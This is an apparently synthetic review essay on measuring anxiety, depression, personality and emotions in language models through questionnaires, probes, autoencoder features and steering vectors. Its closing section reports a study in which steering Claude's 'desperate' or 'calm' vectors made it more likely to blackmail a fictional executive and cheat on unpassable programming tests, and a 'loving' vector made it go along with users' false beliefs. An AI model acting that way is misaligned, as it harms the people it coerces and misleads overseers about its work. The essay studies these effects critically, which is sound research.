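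To test invariance, researchers check whether the same items belong to the same factors in both groups, then whether the $\lambda$ values match, and then whether the $\tau$ values match (or, for ordered options such as "never" and "often", the thresholds between options). Zhicheng Lin (2026) argues in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that nobody should compare the average scores of people and models until a questionnaire has passed all three checks. Without those checks, the statement "GPT-4 reached the human range for high anxiety" only describes where a number falls on a human scale.

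In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) could not validate two personality questionnaires on three OpenAI models. They gave the questionnaires to 365 British adults and collected about 400 sets of answers from each model. One questionnaire, the HEXACO-60, measures six traits with ten items each, and the other measures dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which ruled out factor analysis of its answers. The answers of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to the dark-trait items had too little in common to form factors.

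On the HEXACO-60, the six-factor model fitted the human answers only moderately well, but a more exploratory analysis recovered mostly recognisable traits. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the six-factor model produced impossible correlations above 1, and for GPT-4 it produced no solution. In the exploratory analysis, the first factor for both GPT models consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items.

Reverse-scored items are ones where agreement counts against the trait. "I feel that I am an unpopular person", for example, counts against extraversion, so researchers flip its score. Suppose a model's runs differ only in $A$, how readily it agrees with anything. After flipping, the score on item $i$ is

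$$x_i = s_i A + u_i,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 for ordinary items and −1 for reverse-scored ones, and $u_i$ is unrelated noise. Any two reverse-scored items will then correlate positively, even if one is about parties and the other about art, and together they will form a factor. Peereboom and colleagues did not show that this is what happened, but other researchers have found models that agree with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert".

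Average scores alone would not have revealed these patterns. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, but its cruelty scores rose with its scores for honesty and humility (a correlation of 0.40, against −0.33 in people), which makes the high score less alarming. For GPT-4 the same correlation was −0.22, so a researcher who checked only total scores might have declared the questionnaires valid for that model.

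### Whether the questionnaire is at fault

Peereboom and colleagues suggest that these traits may not exist in language models at all. Their data can't establish this, because the questionnaire may have failed to measure the traits. One HEXACO item, for example, is about fear of travelling in bad weather, and a chatbot never travels. They also tested only two questionnaires and one company's models, as they acknowledge.

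The more serious problem is that Peereboom and colleagues treated repeated runs of one model, at different randomness settings, as if they were a population. Four hundred questionnaires filled in by one person in an afternoon would probably not reveal six personality traits either. Peereboom and colleagues reply that dark traits and honesty should be negatively related even within a single individual. But that relation describes differences between people, and it need not hold across one person's repeated answers.

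In *Assessment and manipulation of latent constructs in pre-trained language models*, Reuben, Slobodin and colleagues (2024) studied 88 models, mostly small relatives of BERT that can't hold a conversation. These models can learn to judge whether one sentence follows from another, so the researchers turned questionnaire items into pairs of sentences. A model might receive "People whom I counted on disappointed me" and score how strongly "It always happened to me" follows. They reasoned that a pessimistic model would more readily treat one disappointment as the rule. They varied the key word and used eight frequency terms from "never" to "always", then normalised the scores so that common words had no advantage.

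They did this for the GAD-7, the PHQ-9 (a depression questionnaire) and a scale for sense of coherence, which is how far a person finds life comprehensible, manageable and meaningful. Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how well a scale's items agree, was 0.71 for anxiety and 0.92 for both depression and sense of coherence. Across the 88 models, anxiety and depression correlated at 0.77, while sense of coherence correlated at −0.75 with anxiety and −0.85 with depression. These correlations are in the same directions as in people.

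The scales may be too strongly correlated. Correcting the correlation between anxiety and depression for unreliability gives $0.765/\sqrt{0.71 \times 0.92} \approx 0.95$, and the two correlations with sense of coherence become −0.93 and −0.92. The three scales therefore barely distinguish three constructs, and a single dimension from gloomy to cheerful would produce much the same figures. Anxiety and depression also overlap heavily in people, but sense of coherence is supposed to be a different construct.

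To test for this, Reuben and colleagues trained seven of the models further on new text. After training on 200 depressive sentences, average depression scores rose from −0.37 to 0.30 on a scale standardised across the 88 models. Anxiety scores also rose, and sense of coherence scores fell. Text expressing a strong sense of coherence had the opposite effects. Hate speech, chosen because it is negative without being depressive, produced no statistically significant change. The researchers took this as evidence that the scales measure more than negative sentiment.

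However, a non-significant result from seven models means little. Hate speech lowered coherence by 0.65, close to the 0.81 for depressive text, and raised depression by 0.37, compared with 0.67. Only anxiety showed a clear contrast, at 0.06 compared with 0.31. General negativity is still a good explanation for much of what the scales measured.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, judged models' answers much more favourably, but they did not use a clinical scale. Their 13 items asked how useful and easy to use Amazon's product recommendations are, and whether the respondent intends to keep buying. They compared 248 shoppers with 500 runs each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Because the models' answers hardly varied, the researchers began each run by assigning a random answer to a random item. The model then answered the remaining items one by one, with all the earlier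 answers in view.

- For convergent validity, items meant to measure the same attitude had to load on it at 0.50 or more. All of them did except one item in Llama 2, at 0.48.
- For discriminant validity, each attitude had to be more closely related to its own items than to the other attitudes. Every model passed. In GPT-4o the figures for an attitude's own items were at least 0.88, and no two attitudes correlated above 0.62.
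- For predictive validity, usefulness and ease of use had to predict the intention to buy. They explained 59.9 per cent of its variance in people, 44.3 per cent in GPT-4o, 37.3 per cent in Llama 3 and under 20 per cent in the two older models.

This procedure builds in much of the coherence it then measures. If the shopper in the transcript finds recommendations enjoyable, a competent model will continue as such a shopper would. It can do this by knowing how attitudes go together, without holding any of them. The answers also predict only other answers to the same questionnaire. Li and colleagues count the models as matching people because both attitudes raised the intention to buy in every group. However, ease of use mattered more than usefulness in people (0.65 against 0.22), and the order was reversed in all four models (in GPT-4o, 0.30 for ease of use and 0.46 for usefulness).

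Both this study and the one by Peereboom and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its answers formed sensible factors when they started from a random opinion and nonsensical ones when they varied by chance. The studies also used different questionnaires, but it would be unwise to read either result as a description of GPT-3.5's internals.

### Lin's case for computational analogues

Lin (2027) argues in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review for the *Annual Review of Psychology*, that even perfect statistics would not show what a model's anxiety score refers to. Lin starts from the realist view that a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and causes the scores. A model may endorse "I worry about the future", but anxiety in people presupposes that they experience time, have a lasting self and have bodies that threats can affect. Nobody has established any of this for current models.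 Lin compares the situation to putting a clinical thermometer in boiling water, where it gives the same maximum reading every time but little information about how hot the water is.

Lin therefore proposes computational analogues, which keep a construct's role in a theory but allow the mechanism in a machine to differ. In the 2026 workflow, Lin advises researchers to remove wording that only makes sense for people, tie the prompts to observable outputs and choose a cautious name. They then have to validate the new measure from the beginning, and rename or refine the construct if validation fails. For hopelessness, a researcher might ask a model to forecast the success of many unrelated projects before and after the model fails a series of tasks, and call the result "generalised failure expectation".

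Rewording a human questionnaire isn't enough to make it suitable for a chatbot. Khadangi and colleagues replaced phrases such as "over the past week" with "over your recent interactions with users". The new wording still assumes a self that lasts from one conversation to the next, but a chatbot with no record of its other conversations has no recent interactions to report on.

Lin's list of what anxiety requires is open to dispute. Goldenberg and Gross don't require a body for emotion, and in the functional sense a model could in principle be anxious. Lin's proposal is also partly functional, since it defines an analogue by its role. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the analogue should have the human name. Lin's caution about names seems right, because readers would otherwise apply decades of findings about patients to a model's "anxiety", though nobody has checked those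 findings in models.

### When answers and behaviour part

A questionnaire is more credible if its results predict something other than questionnaire answers. Lin warns that a model may endorse statements about being conscientious without completing its tasks any more carefully. In the research that Lin summarises, models' self-reported personality mostly correlated weakly with how users perceived them in task-based conversations, although it did match personality profiles that the models had been told to adopt.

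Khadangi and colleagues interrupted some of their sessions with recipe requests and factual questions. The chatbots fully complied with 687 of the 800 requests, despite talking about shame and vigilance in the interviews. An anxious person can also supply a recipe, so their compliance is weak evidence against an anxious state, but it does show that the interviews reveal little about how well a chatbot will work.

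Denials are no more informative. Claude told the same researchers that it had no feelings. Yet in the Anthropic study described in the first section, strengthening a representation of desperation made a Claude model more likely to cheat on a test. Claude could be right that it has no feelings and still have a representation like this one that affects what it does.

Reuben and colleagues report one case in which a model's questionnaire answers and behaviour changed together. After training on the depressive sentences, a small chatbot stopped offering help to a user having a panic attack and replied, "I can't help you, but I wish I could." They call this anecdotal. The gloomy training text could also have changed the reply and the questionnaire scores separately.

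A model's statements about itself matter when a vulnerable user reads them, whether or not they reflect its internals. Coherent questionnaire answers suggest that the model encodes a good deal about how anxious people think and talk. But they can't show whether a score of 14 on the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire comes from a representation of the model's own condition, a representation of a character it is playing, or a learned association between therapy and symptoms.

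Questionnaires are more useful as one outcome in an experiment that changes a model's activations. A researcher could give one of GPT-4's successors a trauma story, remove a candidate anxiety direction, and ask the model to rate the anxiety of itself, the narrator and a calm bystander. The model would then make an unrelated decision about risk. If removing the direction lowered only the narrator's rating, the direction would represent the anxiety of someone in the text. If it lowered the model's rating of itself and made the model take more risks, while the other two ratings stayed the same, there would be some reason to think that the model's self-ratings had been about itself.

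## Evidence from reading symptoms and traits out of activations

A model's questionnaire answers do not show what inside the model produced them. Several researchers have therefore searched models' activations for clinically recognisable symptoms and traits, and they usually find patterns that seem to match. It is harder to tell whether these patterns represent the symptom or trait itself or only the topic and style of texts that mention it.

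### A search that found suicide but not mania

In 2024, *pSAE-chiatry* described a search for mental health features in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. A researcher with psychiatric expertise examined sparse autoencoder units from 25 layers and found 29 related to suicide and 42 related to sadness, but none for mania or paranoia. Prompts about suicide activated one of the suicide units more than prompts about homicide did. Homicide prompts are a better control than neutral text because both subjects involve violent death. Strengthening a suicide unit also changed what the model wrote.

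The counts may overstate the number of distinct features. Researchers normally train a separate autoencoder for each layer, and the residual stream carries information from one layer to the next, so a single suicide direction could appear as a new unit at many depths. The 29 units in 25 layers average only slightly more than one per layer.

The paper concludes from the missing features that the model may have "critical gaps" in handling complex psychiatric symptoms. The search is weak evidence for this, although a model this small may well handle mania badly. Mania is presumably much rarer in ordinary text than sadness, and an autoencoder usually has to be larger to have a separate unit for a rarer concept. Another training run of the autoencoder might also have produced a mania unit, since Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with different random starts share only some of their features.

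Searching for a feature by its label can also miss it. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues autoencoder units, lists one in layer 23 of Gemma-2-2B that a language model labelled as references to psychiatric disorders, particularly schizophrenia. This unit makes Gemma-2-2B more likely to write "DSM", "manic" and, for no obvious reason, the Portuguese word for "sketch". The model may therefore encode mania as part of something broader. For the larger Gemma-2-27B, Neuronpedia lists a unit that most strongly promotes the words "paranoid" and "paranoia". Its label is "delusions and hallucinations", so a search of the labels for paranoia would miss it.

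Ordinary autoencoders cannot target a chosen symptom, so Lee and colleagues added labelled examples to the training to get features for mania symptoms such as grandiosity. If an ordinary autoencoder finds no mania feature, a researcher should at least show that a probe trained on labelled manic text also fails before claiming that the model does not encode mania.

### Three symptom vectors from 51 excerpts

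Zhu and colleagues started from symptoms instead. They took six instruments for defining or measuring depression, including the DSM-5, the Hamilton scale and the PHQ-9, and cut them into 51 short excerpts. A psychiatrist sorted these into 19 about mood (which here includes guilt and poor concentration), 24 about bodily symptoms such as lost sleep or appetite, and 8 about suicidality. A second psychiatrist checked the sorting, and the two resolved disagreements together.

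In a pilot run, excerpts from PROCEED, a list of outcomes that matter to patients, stood apart from those of the other five instruments in the activations of Gemma-3-27B-PT, whatever their clinical content. PROCEED consists of bullet points, and the activations reflected that format. If PROCEED had supplied most of the excerpts for one symptom, the vector named after that symptom might have represented bullet points instead. Zhu and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4 rewrite every text in the study as ordinary prose about a third person, and they reviewed the rewritten texts.

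They then had to choose a layer. At each of 63 points in the network, they compared the distances between the three groups with the distances within them:

$$F = \frac{B/2}{W/48}$$

Here $B$ is the sum of squared distances between groups and $W$ is the sum within groups. The divisors adjust for the number of groups (3 − 1 = 2) and the number of excerpts (51 − 3 = 48). The analysis included only layers where the groups were about equally spread out, because unequal spread can also raise this ratio. It used four measures of distance, each applied to both raw activations and activations rescaled to the same length.

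Zhu and colleagues chose layer 21, where three of the four raw measures peaked, with a highest ratio of 6.91. The other five combinations, which all ignore differences in vector length, peaked between layers 35 and 40. Part of what separates the groups at layer 21 may therefore be the length of the vectors rather than their direction. Layer 21 is still a defensible choice, because the groups passed the test for equal spread less comfortably at the later peaks, but the model has no single obvious "symptom layer".

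### Vectors less than a degree apart

Zhu and colleagues averaged the layer 21 activations over all the tokens in each group's excerpts and called the result a Symptom Vector. The three vectors were nearly parallel. The researchers attribute this to passages about one symptom of depression often mentioning others. The vectors are probably also similar because nothing was subtracted from the averages, so all three include whatever the model computes for any English prose about a person. Averages for unrelated topics, such as recipes and weather reports, might be nearly parallel too.

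An invented example with two numbers per vector shows why this matters:

$$v_{\text{mood}} = (121,\ 1), \qquad v_{\text{suicidality}} = (121,\ -1)$$

The first number measures what all such prose has in common, and only the second distinguishes the symptoms. The angle between the vectors is just under one degree. If a passage $c$ has activations equal to the mood vector, scoring it with $v^\top c$ gives 14,642 for mood and 14,640 for suicidality, so the score barely distinguishes the two symptoms.

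The Gram correction instead finds the mixture of the two vectors that comes closest to the passage. With the vectors as the rows of $V$, the mixture is

$$\beta = G^{-1}Vc, \qquad G = VV^\top,$$

where $G$, the Gram matrix, contains the products of the vectors with themselves and each other. The passage now scores 1 for mood and 0 for suicidality, as it should.

The corrected scores are very sensitive to small changes in activations. A passage at $(121, y)$ scores $(1+y)/2$ for mood and $(1-y)/2$ for suicidality. Changing $y$ from 0 to −2 changes the activations by less than 2 per cent, but it moves the scores from 0.5 on both to −0.5 for mood and 1.5 for suicidality. The condition number of $G$, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, measures this sensitivity. Here it is 29,282/2 = 14,641. Its square root is 121, and the scores respond 121 times as strongly to a change in the second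 number as to an equal change in the first. For the three real vectors, Zhu and colleagues report a condition number of 14,611.6.

They say they addressed the problem by replacing $G^{-1}$ with a pseudoinverse, $G^+$. But as they note, the two are identical whenever $G$ has an ordinary inverse, and a matrix with this condition number has one. Discarding the smallest eigenvalue would have made the scores steadier, but also removed some of the information that distinguishes the symptoms.

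The two scores in the example always add up to 1, because the passage has the same large first number as the vectors. The real scores also appear to add up to about 1, since the median scores for the three groups of new passages described below total 0.99, 1.01 and 1.00. The scores therefore work like shares of a fixed total. A patient with severe depression may have low mood, insomnia and suicidal thoughts together, but a passage describing all three could not score high on every axis.

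### Low mood that scores as suicidality

Zhu and colleagues tested the vectors on 423 passages they had not used to build them, 141 for each symptom group. The passages came from William Styron's memoir *Darkness Visible*, the textbook *Handbook of Depression*, and Reddit posts that a psychologist had labelled by symptom. The table gives the median scores.

| Subject of the passages | Mood axis | Bodily axis | Suicidality axis |
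|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | −0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Bodily symptoms | −0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Suicidality | −0.74 | 0.34 | 1.40 |

Zhu and colleagues emphasise that each group scores highest on its own axis, which is true when the groups are compared on one axis at a time. But all three groups score higher on suicidality than on any other axis. Passages about mood, for example, score −0.08 for mood and 0.85 for suicidality. A clinician who ran one patient's diary through this procedure would be comparing scores across axes, and would usually get a false alarm for suicidality.

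The vectors do carry information about symptoms. If we subtract each column's average from its entries, the mood passages score 0.41 for mood and −0.20 for suicidality, and the other two groups also score highest on their own subject. Memoirs, textbooks and Reddit posts probably differ from clinical questionnaires in ways unrelated to symptoms, and the Gram correction may have magnified a small difference of this kind into a large shift towards suicidality. Recalibrating on ordinary prose might remove the shift, but it would not remove the overlap between individual passages. A quarter of the mood passages scored above 1.08 on suicidality, while a quarter of the suicidality passages scored below 0.95.

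Differences in source may also have distorted the comparison between groups. None of the mood passages came from Reddit, compared with 62 per cent of the bodily passages and 75 per cent of the suicidality passages. Scores on the mood axis fall as the share of Reddit passages rises, so this axis may partly separate books from Reddit posts. Source differences explain the suicidality axis less well, because the bodily passages score only slightly above the mood passages on it even though most of them came from Reddit. Comparing the groups within the textbook alone, which supplied 108 mood, 42 bodily and 22 suicidality passages, would help to settle the question.

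Even without these problems, the scores would not measure how ill anyone is, because the textbook passages describe depression in general and the rewriting removed severity ratings from the questionnaire items. Zhu and colleagues tested whether the activations can be used to identify which symptom a passage is about.

### Telling depressive text from happy text

Symptom scores mean little for text unrelated to depression, so Zhu and colleagues also built a filter. They averaged the three Symptom Vectors and subtracted the average activations for nine positive excerpts, from sources including Li Bai, Tolstoy and the US Constitution, to get a Depression Vector. They then scored 423 depressive passages and 423 descriptions of happy moments by how closely the direction of each text's activations matched this vector. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.789, meaning that a randomly chosen depressive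 passage outscored a randomly chosen happy one 78.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

This was an easy test, since a count of gloomy words might have done as well. Contrasting depressive with happy text also mostly picks out unpleasantness, as in the earlier invented example of anger and hopelessness. Zhu and colleagues partly accept this, calling the vector a "valence gate" and saying it can't reliably classify single passages. The two happy entries with the highest depression scores were "Their sore throat cleared up" and "They went shopping."

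The paper also notes that the study tested only one model and merged nine symptoms into three groups, and that the rewriting may have introduced its own bias. The most important limit, according to the paper, is that agreement with clinicians' labels is not clinical validity, because the study did not compare the scores with anyone's diagnosis, response to treatment or progress over time.

Onysk and Huys (2025), in *Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition*, used a measure closer to a clinical standard. They asked 704 people to write answers to eight open questions about depression symptoms and then complete the PHQ-9. They trained an autoencoder on activations from Gemma-2-9B, using the PHQ-9 scores as labels. For people not included in training, its predictions correlated at about 0.6 or more with scores on individual items. This is a strong result, since the items'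 reliabilities over two weeks are only 0.55 to 0.73.

Onysk and Huys also prompted Gemma-2-9B to choose each person's questionnaire answers based on what the person had written. This worked about as well as reading the model's activations, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.78. Reading the activations also shows where in the model the information is.

### Comparing angles with correlations

Trait directions are more convincing if the traits are related to each other inside the model as they are in people. Hsu and colleagues tested this using 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires, whose 114 items measured 16 traits, including loneliness, neuroticism and empathic concern. They compared the students with 14 Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, half base and half instruct, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

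Sixteen traits form 120 pairs. For each pair, Hsu and colleagues had a correlation across students and a cosine between the model's two trait directions, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The correlation between the two sets of 120 numbers is called the Mantel $r$. Suppose, in an invented example with three traits, that the students' correlations are:

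- −0.5 for loneliness and life satisfaction
- 0.5 for loneliness and negative emotion
- −0.4 for life satisfaction and negative emotion

If the model's cosines are −0.2, 0.3 and −0.1, the Mantel $r$ is above 0.99 even though every relation is weaker in the model, because the statistic compares the pattern of relations and ignores their overall size. To test whether a match could be due to chance, researchers shuffle the trait names thousands of times and recalculate $r$ each time.

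The Mantel $r$ was 0.66 for Qwen 14B Instruct, 0.42 for Qwen 7B Instruct and 0.37 for Llama 8B Instruct. No base model exceeded 0.14, and the smallest instruct models were close to zero. The highest figures are somewhat inflated because Hsu and colleagues chose each model's layer after seeing which one matched the students best. When they instead used the layer nearest 60 per cent of the way through each network, $r$ fell to 0.51 for Qwen 14B Instruct and 0.29 for Qwen 7B Instruct.

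Statistically removing the influence of similar wording in the questionnaires made almost no difference to the match, so wording does not explain it. The match might instead reflect general knowledge about people. A model that has read many accounts of lonely, dissatisfied people could represent loneliness and dissatisfaction similarly without being lonely or dissatisfied itself. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their wording controls do not test this possibility.

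Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, provide some support for that explanation. They built directions for 385 traits in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, one of the models in the Taiwanese study, by having the model act as characters at opposite ends of scales such as joyful to miserable. They compared the directions with volunteers' ratings of 2,000 fictional characters and found a Mantel $r$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the students' answers about themselves.

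The two studies used different traits, languages and procedures, so the gap between 0.77 and 0.42 may have several causes. But we would expect such a gap if the model had learned which traits people believe go together. Geng and colleagues state that their human data measure shared impressions of the characters, not what the characters are really like.

They also found that two dimensions, social warmth and intellectual competence, account for much of the variation among the model's directions. Both run roughly from good to bad. Many of the 16 traits in the student data also divide into pleasant and unpleasant, so one broad good-to-bad dimension could produce much of the 0.66. A much harder test would remove that dimension from both the students' correlations and the model's directions, then compare what remained.

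### Why probes found human structure everywhere

Hsu and colleagues also put each student's answers to one questionnaire into a prompt and had the models predict that student's answers to the other six. The larger models reproduced the pattern of correlations between the students' traits but exaggerated it. For Qwen 14B Instruct, the slope of the model's correlations against the students' was 1.53, so a difference of 0.20 between two of the students' correlations became about 0.31 in the model's answers.

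The researchers recorded the activations just before each answer and trained probes to predict the student's actual answer. Correlations between the predicted traits matched the students' pattern well in all nine models tested this way, with a Mantel $r$ between 0.73 and 0.84. Even Qwen 0.5B Instruct reached 0.73, although the angles between trait directions had barely matched the students' pattern in instruct models that small.

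That agreement is partly to be expected, because the probes were trained on the students' own scores, and any probe that predicts those scores moderately well will reproduce some of the correlations between them. The prompt also contained all of the student's answers to another questionnaire. A statistical model fitted directly to those answers, without a language model, could use loneliness to predict life satisfaction. The shuffling test described earlier shows that the activations carried information about individual students, but this may have been little more than the answers in the prompt. Running the same probes on an untrained network would show how much the trained model added.

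The probes also exaggerated the relations between traits, with slopes from 1.38 to 1.77. Using artificial data, the researchers found that the fitting procedure causes some of this. They used ridge regression, which keeps a probe's weights small so that it does not fit noise. When activations are noisy, ridge probes for different traits tend to rely on the same strong signals. If the probes for loneliness and life satisfaction both mostly detected general contentment, their predictions would have an almost perfect negative correlation, even if the students' real scores were only moderately correlated.

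Hsu and colleagues estimated how large a slope the procedure alone would produce for each model. For Qwen 3B Instruct the estimate was 1.48, slightly more than the observed 1.38, so that model may not exaggerate human relations. For Qwen 14B Instruct it was 1.11, compared with an observed 1.77. These corrections are rough because the researchers had to take their noise estimate from a different analysis. There is some reason to think that the largest model's activations exaggerate human relations, but the corrections can't reliably show by how much.

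### From readable traits to answers

Across the 14 models, those with more human-like angles between directions also exaggerated more in their answers (a correlation of 0.68). The correlation was 0.90 among the seven instruct models but only 0.17 among the seven base models, which weakens the case that the directions produce the answers. Qwen 14B Base had a slope of 1.28 in its answers, although the angles between its directions barely matched the students' correlations (0.13). Producing those answers therefore does not seem to require the arrangement of directions that the researchers measured.

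They also tried steering, which they describe as exploratory. In Llama 8B Instruct, they added each trait's direction just before the model answered a questionnaire item, and recorded how the answers for all 16 traits shifted. If the traits are related in the model as they are in the students, adding the loneliness direction should lower the answers for life satisfaction. After they removed general effects, such as a direction that raises every answer, the pattern of shifts correlated 0.28 with the students' correlations (p = 0.009).

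Those directions came from regressions on the students' scores. The directions found by contrasting high and low profiles gave only 0.14, which could easily be chance (p = 0.216). The evidence of human-like structure had come from the angles of these contrast directions. A separate run on the same model also gave a weaker result than 0.28.

Hsu and colleagues say they have not shown that the model uses these directions when it predicts a student's answers to one questionnaire from their answers to another, which would be mediation. To show it, they could give the model a lonely student's answers, remove the loneliness direction, and check whether the predicted life satisfaction rises while unrelated predictions stay the same. In a conference abstract from earlier in 2026, they had suggested that differences between models' outputs "primarily reflect how these representations are read out".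 In the later paper, they drop that suggestion and say the causal route is unknown.

### When methods disagree about one model

For Qwen 14B Base, the probes gave a close match to the students (0.82), while the contrasts gave almost none (0.13). This gap does not clearly show a failure of convergent validity, because the two methods measured different things. The probes used real students' profiles and read the activations at the end of the prompt. The contrasts used artificial profiles with one trait set to an extreme, and averaged the activations over text the model then wrote. A base model may drift away from the profile as it writes, so the contrasts could find little structure even if the model had encoded the profile well.

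The figures 0.82 and 0.13 also don't compare two measures of any single trait, because each summarises relations among all 16 traits. Testing convergent validity would require scoring the same students for loneliness with each method and correlating the two sets of scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tests whether benchmarks for the same concept rank AI models similarly, and whether they agree with each other more than with benchmarks for different concepts. The same design would suit the student data. If a probe's loneliness scores agreed better with its own neuroticism scores than with loneliness scores from the contrast direction, the scores would depend more on the method than on the trait.

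Campbell and Fiske wanted the methods in such a comparison to be as independent as possible, which is easy to overlook in a network. Two probes trained on the same labelled texts can agree because both learned the same shortcut. An autoencoder trained without labels tends instead to miss things that are there. If a labelled probe and an unlabelled autoencoder unit ranked new passages similarly for mania, that would be much better evidence than agreement between two such probes. If only the probe detected mania, the researcher should first check the probe for shortcuts, then train a larger autoencoder on text with more examples of mania, before concluding that either method is wrong.

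## Evidence from changing activations for emotions and personality traits

A direction can match a trait closely and still have no effect on what the model does. Researchers can test for an effect only by changing the activations, and they have done this most thoroughly for emotions. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is the Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in earlier sections. Emotions are not disorders, but several of the study's 171 emotion words name psychiatric symptoms, such as "anxious", "guilty", "worthless", "paranoid" and "depressed".

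### Making an emotion vector

Claude wrote 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each emotion word, 12 on each of 100 topics, such as a chef who receives a harsh review. The instructions banned the word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through what the characters did, said and thought.

The researchers then ran the stories back through Claude. For each emotion they averaged the residual stream over all its stories, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. From each average $\bar h_e$ they subtracted the average for all emotions:

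$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171}\bar h_k$$

This removes whatever all the emotional stories have in common, which Zhu and colleagues' Symptom Vectors kept. It also contrasts each emotion with many others, not just with cheerful text.

The resulting vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion. To correct for this, the researchers generated dialogues with no emotional content, not even pleasantries such as "Great question!", and found the main directions along which activations varied in them. From each vector, they removed enough of these directions to account for half of that variance, just as ablation removes a direction from activations.

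If emotionless text varies a great deal along some direction, that direction is probably not specific to emotion. The main results held whether or not such directions were removed, but removing them cannot eliminate habits that appear only in emotional writing. In two of the five "nervous" stories printed in the paper, and in one "guilty" story, somebody wipes sweaty palms on their jeans. Sofroniew and colleagues accept that some such confounds probably remain.

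Pleasantness also remains, because desperation is less pleasant than the average emotion. The vectors differed most along a dimension that correlated 0.81 with people's ratings of each emotion's pleasantness. The next largest dimension correlated 0.66 with ratings of arousal, meaning how intense or energetic an emotion is. The researchers don't find this surprising, since a much simpler analysis of the words themselves might give the same result.

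Sorting the vectors into ten groups placed "depressed" with "bored", "sluggish" and "worn out", while "sad", "guilty" and "worthless" were together in another group. Claude's vector for "depressed" therefore seems closer to fatigue than to guilt or low mood, and would poorly represent the disorder as a whole.

### Situations that name no emotion

To check that the vectors respond to meaning, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog has died after 14 years, and in another, the user has just received an eviction notice. The vectors for the implied emotions rose just before Claude's reply. The "loving" vector also rose for all 12 messages, probably because Claude was about to write something kind. The vectors at that point therefore reflect the coming reply as well as the user's feelings.

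In another test, a user reports taking Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain, and only the dose changes between prompts. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, activation of the "afraid" vector increased and activation of the "calm" vector decreased. In a second version, the user says the pain is gone and they feel great, then asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active in later layers when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, although the user sounded equally cheerful.

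This is better evidence than anything in the depression studies that the vector represents something other than wording, since a count of gloomy words would give both messages the same score. But the user in the second version isn't terrified, so the vector could represent the alarm of the character Claude is playing, or just the fact that an overdose is alarming.

### Choosing between 64 activities

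The researchers next tested whether the vectors affect Claude's choices. They asked it to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, which made 4,032 questions. From the answers they gave each activity an Elo score, the rating system used in chess. On the usual scale, the chance of choosing activity A over activity B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},$$

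where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their scores. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting tables 1374, and defrauding elderly people 583.

They also measured each vector's activation while Claude read about each of the 64 activities. An activity's Elo score correlated 0.71 with the activation of the "blissful" vector and −0.74 with that of the "hostile" vector.

Sixteen of the activities were unsafe or misaligned, such as planning a terrorist attack, and Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such requests. Without those sixteen, the correlation for "blissful" in the published scores is only about 0.49. The favourite activity, admitting uncertainty, scored 2885 but barely activated the "blissful" vector (0.004). Boring work scored only 1159 but activated it far more (0.023).

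For the causal test, the researchers added a vector to the activations on the words describing half the activities and left the other half unchanged. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' preference scores by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. If Claude had chosen an activity over a particular alternative half the time, it would now choose that activity about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile". The researchers repeated this with 35 vectors. The better a vector had predicted preference, the more it shifted preference when added, with a correlation of 0.85.

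This result is stronger evidence than a prose answer would have been. Adding the "angry" vector directly makes words such as "rage" more likely, so angry prose might show only that effect. Here Claude had to answer A or B, so some computation between the altered words and the answer must have used the vector.

The size of the shifts is less trustworthy because the added vectors were half as long as the activations. When Claude was asked to describe defrauding elderly people under somewhat weaker "blissful" steering, it called this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At the strength used in the preference test, it wrote about brightening someone's day and didn't mention fraud. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from Claude misreading the activity.

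The 35 vectors are also not 35 independent tests. How well a vector predicted preference depended largely on how pleasant its emotion was (a correlation of 0.76), so a single dimension from unpleasant to pleasant could produce much of the 0.85 result. The experiment is good evidence that Claude's choices depend on something like pleasantness, but it does little to show that they depend on specific emotions, such as bliss as distinct from pride.

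Even the link with pleasantness may not hold in other models. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) cites a later Anthropic analysis in which models' task preferences correlated with high-arousal emotions (0.35 to 0.43) but not consistently with pleasantness (−0.14 to 0.22). In Claude Sonnet 4.5, preference had correlated with pleasantness and, if anything, with low arousal.

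In the preference experiment, steering also revealed a difference between layers that decoding did not. The "blissful" and "hostile" vectors predicted preference about equally well at every layer, but adding them had a strong effect only in the middle layers.

### Desperation, calm and misconduct

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered Claude in tests of misaligned behaviour. Strengthening "desperate" or weakening "calm" made it more likely to blackmail a fictional executive and to cheat on programming tests that it could not pass honestly. The opposite changes made both less likely. Strengthening "loving" made Claude more willing to go along with users' false beliefs, and weakening it made Claude harsher.

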